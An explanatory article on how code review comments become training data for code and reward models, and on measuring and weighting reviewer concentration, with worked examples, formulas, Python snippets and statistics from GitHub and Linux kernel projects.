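# Weighting code review comments when a few maintainers write most of them

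## How code review comments become training data

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it is merged. The reviewer leaves comments and the author revises the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer is satisfied. Code review tools keep a record of these exchanges, which people now use to train language models that write code, write reviews, or score either one. In many projects, a few people write most of the comments, so a model trained on them can learn those people's personal preferences as well as their knowledge.

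On GitHub, a code-hosting site, developers submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge code from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the author usually makes a branch, commits changes to it, opens the pull request, discusses and updates it with collaborators, and merges it when it is ready. Reviewers attach their comments to particular lines of the *diff*, which shows the lines the change adds and removes.

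A *maintainer* is a person with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project or part of it. A *code owner* is a person or team that the project formally lists, in a file called CODEOWNERS, as responsible for certain files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the site requests a review from the owner whenever a pull request changes those files, and the project can require an owner's approval before merging. Some of the concentration in review data therefore comes from the tooling, because the same few people get the request every time.

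The maintainers who write most of the comments do several jobs at once. Google requires three kinds of approval for a change: another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, a code owner agrees that it belongs in that part of the codebase, and someone certified in the programming language checks its style. Usually one person gives all three, and that person's comments are stored together without labels showing which job each one was for.

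### From a remark to a training example

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example. A Go function decodes a list of arguments in a loop and declares a variable, `argBytes`, on every pass. The reviewer writes, "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" and the code's author moves that line above the loop. The original code, the comment and the revised code form a triplet. The paper uses a dataset of 176,616 such triplets from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages.

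One way to use a triplet is to train the model to reproduce the reviewer's comment word for word from the diff. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025), each example has an instruction ("Generate a review comment for the following code snippet"), the diff as input, and the human comment as the desired output. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the reviewer's words.

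A model can also be trained to imitate the revision that follows a comment. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, trained models at Meta on 64,000 pairs of a review comment and the patch an engineer wrote in response. On a test set of 206 pairs, the resulting model reproduced the engineer's patch exactly 68% of the time, against 59% for GPT-4o, a general model that had not been trained on Meta's code. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's fix worked but called an outdated PHP function, while the trained model used the newer functions and idioms that Meta's engineers prefer. At least in that case, imitation taught the model Meta's house style.

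Raw pull requests and review comments usually need heavy filtering before they can be used for training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept about 19%. The discarded ones included many that changed no core source files, came from bots, or were never merged. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, read a random sample of 383 diff-comment pairs from a widely used dataset and judged 184 of them (48%) unfit to teach a model to write useful feedback from the diff alone. Over half of the unfit comments asked for no change, and many of those were questions. Of the other unfit comments, 61 depended on something outside the diff and 25 were too vague to act on.

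At Meta, two domain experts checked an initial 5,000 pairs to see whether the comment called for a code change, whether it said clearly what to change, and whether the later patch made that change. About 2,900 pairs met all three criteria. Maddila and colleagues later paid annotators to enlarge the set to 18,000 pairs and trained a classifier on some of their annotations to select 46,000 more.

### The preference pair and its loss

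The other use of the triplet drops the comment's wording and keeps the code change it led to. The reviewer looked at the original code and asked for something different, and the author supplied it. This gives a *preference pair*, two versions of the same thing with a label for the one a person preferred, in this case the revised code. The label records the reviewer's preference, since the author was presumably content with the first version.

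A *reward model* learns from such labels to give a numerical score. Developers then use the score to train another model, or to choose among its outputs. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another. *CodeScaler* (2026) has it in its plain form for two pieces of code that answer the same problem. Write $q$ for the task, $c^+$ for the preferred code, $c^-$ for the other and $r$ for the score:

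$$P(c^+ \succ c^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the revised code scores 2 points higher than the original, the probability is 0.88; if it scores 2 points lower, 0.12. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. With a weight $w_i$ on the comment behind pair $i$, the loss is

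$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \,\log \sigma\big(r(q_i,c_i^+) - r(q_i,c_i^-)\big)$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. Before weighting, a pair contributes 0.69 if its two scores are equal, 0.13 if the model ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 if it ranks the pair incorrectly by 2 points. A comment with weight 3 counts the same as three copies of it with weight 1.

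### Scoring code and scoring comments

Some reward models score code and others score review comments, and the two kinds need different labels.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) is a current example for code. It presents a family of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on more than 350,000 preference pairs that cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Many pairs consist of the code before and after a real GitHub commit, so they resemble the original and revised code in a review, although they don't come from review comments. The training loss adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one that continues training the model to produce the preferred code and one that discourages extreme scores. On the paper's own benchmark, the largest model picks the preferred version 94% of the time for correctness and 88% for readability and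 maintainability.

For comments, *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to score a review given the proposed change. A commit's review data counted as positive if the commit had both review comments that people marked as resolved and comments on lines that changed in the merged code, and as negative otherwise. The resulting dataset had 174,661 positive and 114,458 negative examples. The main loss has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but compares a good and a bad review of the same change instead of two pieces of code. Because this loss depends only on differences between scores, a second term trains the model to classify each review by itself, which gives the score a fixed meaning.

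That labelling rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it records only whether the author complied. An author who needs a maintainer's approval has good reason to comply with any request, whether it prevents an outage or moves a blank line. Code pairs have the same weakness. A comment-scoring model can also learn the maintainer's phrasing, since its input includes the comment text.

### Count times weight

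Each comment enters the sum in the loss once, multiplied by its weight. If all of one reviewer's comments carry the same weight, that reviewer's influence on training is the number of comments times the weight on each. Reweighting can limit a dominant reviewer's influence only by changing this product. Dividing the product by the total over all reviewers gives the *reviewer share*, the fraction of the total training weight that comes from one person's comments.

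A reviewer's share of the training data describes their weight in the training objective, but their influence on the model can differ from that share for two reasons. First, pairs that the model already gets right affect it less as training proceeds, so a reviewer whose preferences are easy to predict will have less influence later in training than their share suggests. Second, when the training text is the comment itself, a loss summed over words gives long comments more influence than short ones. Averaging the loss over the words in each comment removes this effect.

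The arithmetic below uses an invented project with invented numbers. Its ten reviewers, A to J, have written 10,000 comments in total, and each comment yields one training example.

| Reviewer | Comments | Share, all weights 1 | Share, A's weight 2 | Share, A's weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| B | 1,500 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 1,000 | 10% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
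| D | 800 | 8% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| E | 500 | 5% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| F to J, each | 240 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Leaving every weight at 1 gives A half of the training signal, though it can look like the neutral choice. If weights rise with experience and A is the most experienced reviewer, A's share can be even larger. Cutting A's weight from 1 to 0.5 still leaves A with a third of the signal, well ahead of B.

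Whether that is bad depends on what A's comments contain.

### Expertise, convention and taste

Suppose the invented project handles payments, and a newcomer sends A this Python function, which tries up to three times to charge a card:

```python
def charge(card, amt):
    for _ in range(3):
        try:
            return gateway.post(card, amt)
        except Timeout:
            pass
    return None
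```

A leaves three comments. The first points out that a timeout doesn't mean the payment failed, so a retry may charge the customer twice unless each attempt carries the same request key. The second asks for `amount` in place of `amt`. The third asks the author to delete `return None`, because Python returns `None` anyway. The author does all of it:

```python
def charge(card, amount):
    key = new_request_key()
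    for _ in range(3):
        try:
            return gateway.post(card, amount, key=key)
        except Timeout:
            pass
```

The remark about double charging is *expertise*. It rests on a fact about how the payment gateway behaves, and a test could confirm it. The request for `amount` is a *project convention*: all ten reviewers ask for full words in names, though another project might accept `amt`. The objection to `return None` is *reviewer taste*, a preference that one reviewer applies consistently but that colleagues don't share and the project's written rules don't include. Reviewers B to J approve functions with or without that line.

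The preference pair records none of these distinctions, only that the second function was preferred to the first, so a model may learn to favor the missing `return None` as readily as the request key. Splitting the revision into three pairs, one per comment, would help a little. Maddila and colleagues found that developers commonly answer several comments in one patch, so their annotators had to isolate the part that addressed each comment. Paul and colleagues had a similar problem with commits and used several language models to filter out those with more than one purpose. But even a clean pair for `return None` looks just like a clean pair for the request key, and distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as what B to J do with similar code.

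Ordinary data cleaning might make matters worse. Nothing in the diff shows how the gateway treats a timeout, so under the scheme of Centellas-Claros and colleagues the comment about double charging would probably count as context-dependent and unfit for training. The comment about `return None` needs no outside knowledge and would pass. Filtering on that criterion alone would remove comments that draw on expertise and keep those that express personal taste. Centellas-Claros and colleagues also call for richer context in the input, which would be a better remedy here than cleaning.

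A written style guide settles some cases. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* says the company's guide "serves as law", and Slab's copy of Google's review standard treats any purely stylistic point outside the guide as personal preference. That rule is useful for ending arguments between engineers, but it is too strict for sorting training data, because reviewers can share a preference that nobody has written down.

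In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common that is, using decisions that included whether GitHub pull requests merged. They compared models limited to programs and written criteria with models trained directly on the texts and outcomes. For software engineering, the written criteria did not capture 8% to 28% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. They ruled out several other explanations for this remainder, but don't claim to have shown that it is unspoken shared knowledge. They put personal preference in a separate term, together with noise. That separation would be unreliable in a project like the invented one, because A's taste is consistent and accounts for half the data. A model could predict it well, so it would look like something the whole project shares.

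Say A has asked 300 times for `return None` to be deleted. If all comments are weighted equally, those requests make up 3% of the training signal, while all 240 of F's comments make up 2.4%.

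## Measuring how much of the review data comes from a few people

The comments in the invented payments project were already sorted by person. A real project's log lists accounts, and some people have two, while others are run by programs. The first step in measuring concentration is therefore to work out which person or program wrote each comment.

Each person's share should be measured by how much their data counts in training. For a model trained on comments, this means adding up the comments that survive filtering, each multiplied by its training weight if the weights differ. Filtering has to come first because it can remove half the comments and affects reviewers unevenly. A reviewer who mostly asks questions will probably lose more comments than one who mostly asks for changes. Research on review activity usually counts reviewed pull requests instead, so a person who leaves thirty remarks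 on a change counts the same as a person who approves it without a word. Such figures are therefore only a rough guide to who writes the comments.

### From accounts to people

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) merged accounts using GitHub's link between a username and an email address where one existed. Otherwise it matched names by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. This will sometimes merge two people with similar names. The twenty or so busiest accounts are worth checking by hand, since mistakes there change the result most.

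Published data often makes it easy to find missed merges, where one person is counted as two. In the 2026 reviewer rankings for netdev, the Linux kernel's networking mailing list, Kuniyuki Iwashima appears in both 12th and 44th place by number of messages, presumably after posting from two addresses. Different people can also be counted as one. Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1* noticed that some authors of semi-automated fixes share one email address.

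The next step is to identify bot accounts. Hajari and colleagues ranked accounts by activity, searched for names containing "bot", and read the comments of each suspect. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, checked CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset of GitHub review comments. They looked for names that had the "bot" suffix or appeared on an established list, then inspected the matches and put back any that turned out to be people. In the training portion they found nine bots, which had written 1,207 of about 150,000 comments. That is less than 1% of the comments, but an average of 134 per bot, compared with about 13 per reviewer account overall.

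The comments in that dataset date from 2011 to 2022, so most of its bots were style checkers and similar tools. Reviewers built on language models are harder to deal with.

### From shares to a single number

Once every comment has a person attached, several measures can condense the list of reviewer shares into one number.

The *top-20% share* is the fraction of comments that the busiest fifth of reviewers wrote. In the invented project, that fifth is A and B, who wrote 65% of the comments.

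The *Lorenz curve*, which economists use for income, avoids choosing a cutoff. It lines the reviewers up from least to most active and plots the running total of their comments. In the invented project the least active half wrote 12% of the comments, the least active 80% wrote 35%, and everyone except A wrote 50%. If all ten had written equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The *Gini coefficient* is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. With $n$ reviewers and shares $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$,

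$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_i - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and $1 - 1/n$ when one person writes everything. For the invented project it is 0.57.

The *effective number of reviewers* is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For reviewers A to J the sum is $0.50^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.05^2 + 5 \times 0.024^2 = 0.294$, of which A contributes 0.25. The effective number is therefore about 3.4 out of 10, meaning the data are as concentrated as if between three and four people had written equal amounts. The sum is also the probability that two comments drawn at random with replacement come from the same person.

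A few lines of Python compute all but the curve, given one total per reviewer:

```python
def concentration(totals):
    x = sorted(totals)
    n = len(x)
    s = [t / sum(x) for t in x]
    top20 = sum(s[-max(1, round(n / 5)):])
    gini = 2 * sum(i * v for i, v in enumerate(s, 1)) / n - (n + 1) / n
    effective = 1 / sum(v * v for v in s)
    return top20, gini, effective
```

The measures can disagree badly, as some variations on the invented project show.

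| Version of the project | Top-20% share | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands, all weights 1 | 65% | 0.57 | 3.4 |
| A's comments weighted 2 | 77% | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| A's comments weighted 0.5 | 53% | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| A's comments split evenly over two accounts | 50% | 0.48 | 5.9 |
| 90 passers-by added, one comment each | 99% | 0.95 | 3.5 |

A missed merge raises the effective number more here than halving A's weight does, though the data are exactly as concentrated as before. The passers-by make the data look more concentrated. They add only 90 comments to 10,000, and A still has half the data, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.57 to 0.95 and the top-20% share from 65% to 99%, because both depend on how many people count as reviewers. Public projects on GitHub have many passers-by. For training data, the effective number and the largest single share are therefore the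 better measures to use, and the top-20% share is mainly useful for comparison with published work.

### How unevenly open-source projects share the work

Published work mostly uses the top-20% share. In a study of how to assign reviewers better, Hajari and colleagues first measured how five large projects divided the reviewing of more than 80,000 pull requests. Three of them, CoreFX, CoreCLR and Roslyn, are parts of Microsoft's .NET programming platform. The other two are community projects, the Rust programming language and Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Hajari and colleagues defined a reviewer as anyone who commented on a file, asked for changes, or approved or rejected the pull request.

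| Project | Reviews done by the top 20% | Reviews per month, median reviewer | Reviews per month, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreFX | 82% | 2 | 28 |
| CoreCLR | 75% | 2 | 25 |
| Roslyn | 76% | 4 | 51 |
| Rust | 84% | 2 | 34 |
| Kubernetes | 82% | 3 | 37 |

In these projects, a reviewer at the 95th percentile did 12 to 17 times as many reviews in a month as the median reviewer. Hajari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in six other projects, including Apache and Linux, where the median reviewer took part in two or three reviews a month and the reviewer at the 95th percentile took part in 13 to 36. In Rust, the busiest 1.5% of developers did a quarter of the reviews.

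That is strong evidence that a minority does most of the reviewing, but it doesn't show whether one person dominates. Suppose a project has 100 reviewers and the top 20 do 80% of the reviews. If the top 20 split their reviews equally, and the other 80 do too, the effective number of reviewers is about 31. If one of the top 20 does half of all the reviews, the other 19 split 30% equally, and the remaining 80 split 20% equally, the effective number is about 3.9. The top-20% share is 80% in both cases, but a reward model would be much more likely to learn one person's taste in the second.

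### The reviewer behind the average comment

The CodeReviewer dataset comes closer to answering the question about one person. For a training experiment, Lin and colleagues calculated the reviewer's *review ownership* for each comment, meaning the share of the repository's earlier closed pull requests on which that person had commented. It averaged 0.21 over the 141,259 comments in their cleaned training set.

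This is an average over comments, not people, so someone with a thousand comments counts a thousand times. It is therefore related to the effective number. In the invented project, averaging the reviewer's share over all 10,000 comments gives 0.294, the sum of squares from before, while averaging over the ten people gives only 0.1. If ownership were the same as reviewer share, an average of 0.21 would correspond to an effective number of about 4.8.

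The ownership figures in a repository are not quite shares of its review comments. They can add up to more than 1 because several people can review one pull request, and a pull request that nobody comments on lowers everyone's figure. The average covers 519 repositories, and the standard deviation is 0.21, as large as the average, so the dataset mixes comments from people who rarely review in a repository with comments from people who review almost everything. About five effective reviewers per repository is therefore only a plausible guess at the typical level of concentration.

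Two other patterns in these figures are more reliable. Concentration is higher in smaller projects and in smaller parts of a project. The validation and test sets come from repositories with fewer pull requests, and their average ownership is 0.31. In the training set, the average rises from 0.21 for the whole repository to 0.25 for the top-level directory that contains the code, and to 0.31 for the immediate folder. The same reviewers had made a much smaller share of the repository's earlier commits, 8% on average, so counting commits would be a poor substitute for counting reviews.

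### The Linux kernel, whole and in part

Reviewing in the Linux kernel seems less concentrated. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted the release's Reviewed-by tags, which are lines in a commit's description that name someone who reviewed it. The release came out in February 2026 and included work from 2,141 developers. Charles Keepax had the most tags, with 310, or 2.8% of the total. The next reviewer had 1.7%, and the top 16 together had about 21%.

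Most of what Keepax reviewed, however, was audio drivers. The kernel is divided into subsystems with their own maintainers, so its top reviewer may have no influence on how most of the code looks. *More development statistics*, a post on the kernel developers' blog site, argues for counting by subsystem. A list of the top 20 covers only 20 people out of thousands, and around 700 take part in discussions on the networking mailing list alone during each release.

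By that count, reviewing is far more concentrated in networking than in the kernel as a whole. The netdev rankings for the year to late March 2026 rank reviewers by how many *change sets* they replied to. A change set is a patch or a series of patches posted together. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who also compiles the statistics, accounts for about 19% of the top 50's total. He, Simon Horman, Andrew Lunn and Paolo Abeni together account for about half. Their true shares are somewhat lower because the total leaves out more than a thousand people who replied less often.

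Some of the gap between 2.8% and 19% comes from counting different things. Kicinski leads the networking reviewers but isn't among the 16 top reviewers in Corbet's article. Kicinski is first in the article's list of Signed-off-by tags that maintainers add when they apply someone else's patch, with 991, or 7.5% of the kernel's total. A maintainer who argues over a patch on the mailing list and then applies it leaves a sign-off but may never add a Reviewed-by tag. Measuring concentration from review tags alone could therefore miss the person who writes the most comments.

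The choice of unit matters for training because a model can learn different preferences for different code. Suppose a project has ten subsystems of equal size, and a different reviewer writes all the comments in each. The effective number of reviewers is 10 for the whole project but 1 within each subsystem. The overall figure would not raise concern, but a reward model could still learn ten separate sets of personal taste, because the code in a diff usually identifies its subsystem. The calculation should be run for the whole dataset and for each subsystem with enough comments to make it worthwhile.

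Dividing the data by time also shows how the balance between reviewers changes. Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.3*, recorded 276 threads with a reply from Kicinski and 118 with one from Horman over 68 days. Two releases later, in Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.5*, Horman was well ahead of Kicinski. In the 7.1 cycle, in spring 2026, Kicinski wrote about a third of the review messages from the top 15 reviewers, up from about a quarter over the year to March.

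The top four reviewers for Linux 6.5 were Horman, Kicinski, Lunn and Abeni, the same four as in 2026 but in a different order. Collecting three more years of comments would therefore make a networking dataset larger but not much more varied.

### What companies have published

Figures for closed company code are scarce. Hajari and colleagues discuss a study of Microsoft by Asthana and colleagues, which found that the average developer had between 1.3 and 2.7 open reviews a day on small projects and 8.4 on a large one. The study reported no medians or measures of spread. In the five open-source projects, the daily averages were similar to those of Microsoft's small projects, ranging from 1.8 to 2.9, but the median reviewer had only one or two reviews and the reviewer at the 95th percentile had between five and eight. Microsoft's reviews could be similarly skewed, but the averages don't establish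 this, and Hajari and colleagues leave the question open.

CoreFX, CoreCLR and Roslyn may be the best available substitute, since a company leads all three in public. Their top-20% shares of 75% to 82% are close to the 82% and 84% of the two community projects, which suggests that paid staff and corporate management don't by themselves spread reviewing evenly. But outsiders can comment on these projects too, and the example of the 90 passers-by shows how much occasional reviewers can raise the top-20% share. A closed repository has few passers-by, so its share could be lower even if its busiest reviewer had just as much influence. Anyone with access to a company's review log can measure that company's concentration directly.

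Rankings of companies are a poor guide to concentration, because one person can account for a company's entire review count. In the networking statistics for 6.5, the chip company Corigine came first with a review count of 46, the same count as Horman, who worked there. Horman then moved to Red Hat. In the figures from Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.7*, Corigine had disappeared and Red Hat was first "with quite some margin". A dataset labelled by employer would show one dominant source replacing another, although the same reviewer had only changed jobs.

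Published rankings can also change the behavior they measure. *More development statistics* reports that the share of patches applied by networking maintainers that had review tags rose from around 30% to 65% in the period when the rankings began to appear. By April 2026, according to Kicinski, a company whose staff posted more patches than they reviewed could wait up to two days longer for a review. Some of the reviewing these incentives encourage will be careful and some may be done for the score, but counting comments doesn't show which is which.

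### What a CODEOWNERS file changes

A CODEOWNERS file triggers automatic review requests to the people it lists, so it should concentrate reviewing among them. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) measured what happened when projects adopted one, using 844,492 pull requests from 222 popular repositories. The study compared the year before adoption with the year after, leaving out the month on either side of adoption.

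The people named in the file did review more after it was adopted. In the 139 repositories that listed individuals and not only teams, the designated owners' review activity rose by 61% while the number of pull requests rose by 27%, or 26% more reviewing per pull request. Their approvals and merges per pull request rose by 36%. In a regression that accounted for existing trends, the increase appeared as a jump at the time of adoption.

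Lulla and colleagues also counted everyone else's activity in those repositories, to see whether the owners were adding reviews or taking them over. The total number of review actions per pull request barely changed, but the shares did:

| Group | Share of review actions before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Designated owners | 20% | 25% |
| Other people who wrote at least 5% of a file's lines | 45% | 32% |
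| Everyone else | 35% | 43% |

So the file shifted reviewing towards the people it named by only five percentage points. More reviewing moved from the code's main authors to people who were neither named in the file nor main authors, which hardly looks like concentration. The effect may be modest partly because people don't always respond to review requests. In the median repository of the 120 with enough data, an owner approved 41% of the pull requests for which the file named an individual.

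These are shares of groups, and five points spread over a dozen owners would matter much less than five points for one. The single-owner case is plausible, because the median CODEOWNERS file names a single individual. Projects also tend to be growing when they adopt the file, and Lulla and colleagues could not separate the effect of automatic requests from that of other changes made at the same time. For a particular dataset, one can check directly who gained by comparing reviewer shares before and after the date the file first appeared in the project's history.

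### Counting AI reviewers

Bots that review code with language models make the count harder, partly because it is unclear whether to include them. Suppose the invented project adds one, and it writes 5,000 comments. Counting it as an eleventh reviewer raises the effective number from 3.4 to 4.1, so the project looks less dependent on A even though no more people have contributed. Leaving the bot out of the count while keeping its comments in the training set would also be misleading, because the bot would supply a third of the data. It is more sensible to report the bot's share separately and calculate the effective number over people only.

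Removing the bot's own comments doesn't remove its effect on the comments people write. Networking developers introduced their own AI reviewer in the 7.0 release cycle, and a separate one, Sashiko, arrived in the 7.1 cycle. According to Kicinski, Sashiko seems much better at finding bugs, but most of the bugs it finds are unrelated to the change under review, and it also reports uncertain findings. Maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews. The list also had 21% more messages than in the 6.18 cycle, though a wave of newcomers contributed to that too.

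Some of a maintainer's messages in such a period are therefore replies to a bot. They raise that person's count but may contain little about the patch itself. They could still help train a model that scores review comments, because a maintainer who explains why a bot is wrong has judged its comment. But they are misleading examples of how to review code, so it makes sense to count them separately.

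Revisions also need to be checked for changes prompted by bots. Kicinski reports that contributors react to the AI reviews as soon as they appear, and often incorporate incorrect feedback. If a person and a bot have both commented on a patch, a preference pair built from the next version may credit the person with an incorrect change that was prompted by the bot's comment.

AI work that reaches the record under a human name is the hardest to count. In August 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, attributed the unusual number of late fixes in version 7.2 to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026), though people still wrote and submitted the patches. Reviewers can also paste a model's remarks into their own comments, where no "bot" suffix identifies them. If ten reviewers use the same model,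 their comments could reflect one set of habits, and the effective number would be too high. Comments from before these tools became common avoid this problem, but they are the oldest in the dataset.

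## Estimating a reviewer's expertise from ownership and history

Counting a project's review comments shows who writes most of them, but not how well each reviewer knows the code. Few projects record this knowledge, so researchers estimate it from the code each reviewer wrote, the changes they reviewed, and what authors did in response to their earlier comments.

### Ownership at the time of the comment

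The most common estimates are review ownership and its counterpart for writing code, *authoring ownership*, which is the share of earlier commits that one developer made. Lin and colleagues calculate both separately for every comment. For a developer $D$, a part of the project $G$, and the time $t$ at which $D$ posted the comment,

$$\text{authoring}(D,G,t) = \frac{\text{commits to } G \text{ by } D \text{ before } t}{\text{all commits to } G \text{ before } t}$$

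$$\text{review}(D,G,t) = \frac{\text{pull requests in } G \text{ closed before } t \text{ that } D \text{ commented on}}{\text{all pull requests in } G \text{ closed before } t}$$

A single comment counts as a review, whether it is on a line of code or in the general discussion. The commit count leaves out merge commits, which combine branches and don't represent new authoring.

Without the cutoff at $t$, a reviewer's early comments would get credit for knowledge the reviewer acquired later. For example, someone who joined a project in 2015 and led it by 2022 was still a newcomer when writing the 2015 comments.

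$G$ can be the whole repository, a *subsystem* (a top-level directory) or a *package* (the folder that directly contains the file). For the Linux file `arch/arm64/kernel/module.c`, the subsystem is `arch` and the package is `arch/arm64/kernel`. A pull request counts towards a directory if it changes at least one file there. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that directories only approximate how developers think about a system's structure.

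In code, review ownership takes a few lines:

```python
def review_ownership(person, area, when, pulls):
    past = [p for p in pulls if p.closed < when and area in p.areas]
    if not past:
        return None
    return sum(person in p.commenters for p in past) / len(past)
```

`p.areas` lists the repository, subsystems and packages that the pull request touched. The function returns `None` for a new folder because nobody has a history there yet, which is different from a reviewer having no experience with an existing folder.

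An example from Lin and colleagues shows why it matters whether ownership is measured across the repository, subsystem or package. A reviewer of some C# code pointed out that one line would crash if a new value was null. This person had reviewed 37% of the pull requests and written 33% of the commits in the package folder, but only 3% and 1% in both the subsystem and the repository. Research on ownership traditionally sets the threshold for a major contributor at 5%, so the repository figures would class this reviewer as a minor one.

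### Recency and declared ownership

Both shares count a review from six years ago the same as one from last week. A tool called cHRev, which recommends reviewers for new changes, also takes recency into account. Hajari and colleagues, who reimplemented it, give its score for developer $D$ on file $F$ as

$$x(D,F) = \frac{C_D}{C} + \frac{W_D}{W} + \frac{1}{|T_D - T| + 1}$$

$C_D$ is the number of review comments $D$ has made on the file, $W_D$ the number of working days on which $D$ commented, and $T_D$ the last day $D$ worked on it. $C$, $W$ and $T$ are the corresponding figures for everyone together. Each term is at most 1, so the maximum score for a file is 3. For a change that touches several files, $D$'s score is the sum of the scores for those files.

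Suppose a file has 100 comments from 40 working days. One developer wrote 60 of them on 20 different days, but stopped 30 days before the most recent comment. That developer scores 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.03 = 1.13. Another developer wrote only the most recent comment and scores 0.01 + 0.03 + 1 = 1.04, nearly as much. The recency term depends on the date of the file's last comment, not today's date, so the last person to comment on a file abandoned five years ago still gets the full point. These flaws may do little harm when the aim is to find someone to ask, but they make the score a poor estimate of expertise.

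WhoDo, a recommender from Microsoft, scores people by dividing their number of past changes or reviews by the days since the last one, for both the file and its folder. It then lowers the score of people with many open reviews. That adjustment makes sense for assigning work but should be left out of a training weight, because a reviewer's workload doesn't reduce their expertise.

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, define a gentler measure that gives newer commits more weight. They number a file's commits from 1 for the oldest to $n$ for the newest, add up the numbers of the reviewer's commits, and divide by the sum of all the numbers. With five commits, a reviewer who made the last two gets (4 + 5)/15 = 0.60, and one who made the first two gets (1 + 2)/15 = 0.20. Plain authoring ownership would give both 0.40. The same calculation would work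 for reviews, and it seems a better starting point than cHRev for weighting comments.

Most tests of reviewer recommenders check whether the tool names the people who did each review. Hajari and colleagues object that this assumes those people were the right choice. A high score shows that the tool can predict a project's reviewing habits, so where three maintainers do most of the reviewing, it can score well by naming the same three every time.

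A CODEOWNERS file is a different kind of evidence, because someone in the project has decided who is responsible for what. It is often missing or too coarse to help. Lulla and colleagues found one in only 675 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of the 645 files they could parse, 244 had a single rule that assigned the whole repository to the same owners, so those files can't be used to tell who knows which part.

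The people listed are not always active either. Lulla and colleagues report that 79% of the individual owners were not among their repository's 100 most frequent committers. That figure probably exaggerates the problem in a typical project. The files name 16 individuals on average but the median file names one, so a few very long lists supply most of the owners, and most people on a list of several hundred can't be among the top 100 committers. Still, in a sample of ten owners from outside the top 100, three had no commits, pull requests or reviews from 2022 to 2024, while another had reviewed 127 pull requests. A listing is therefore most useful as a yes-or-no flag, taken from the version of the file in force when the reviewer posted the comment and used alongside the ownership figures.

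### Whether experience predicts better comments

None of these scores measures the quality of a comment. They are useful as weights only if people with higher scores write better comments.

Experienced developers believe that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review. Kononenko and Baysal (2015), in *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality*, surveyed 88 core developers of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The developers rated 13 possible influences on review quality, and Lin and colleagues describe the agreement about reviewer experience as close to uniform. Of the 86 people who answered an open question about what makes a review well done, 33 mentioned thorough feedback, 26 mentioned understanding the patch or the codebase, and only 7 mentioned catching bugs. The survey went only to people who had submitted or reviewed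 at least 15 patches in a year, so the people rating the importance of experience were experienced themselves.

The largest measurement comes from Microsoft. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) asked seven developers to rate 145 comments they had received. The researchers then labelled another 844 comments themselves, trained a classifier on the combined set, and ran it on 1.5 million comments from five projects. The classifier labelled 65.5% of those comments as useful.

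Comments were much more likely to be useful if the reviewer had reviewed the file before. Between 32% and 37% of comments from people who had never reviewed the file were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had. The rate kept rising until about the fifth review of the file, then levelled off at 70% to 80%. Having changed the file before helped less. The rate rose from 60% to 71% in Bing but only from 62% to 63% in Exchange, and people who had changed a file ten times did no better than people who had changed it once. In four of the five projects, the rate also rose during a reviewer's first year at the company and then stayed about the same.

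Part of the gap between newcomers and others comes from how a useful comment is defined. People new to a file often ask questions to understand it, and the developers interviewed did not consider such questions useful. Data cleaning removes many questions, so the gap is probably smaller among the comments left in a training set.

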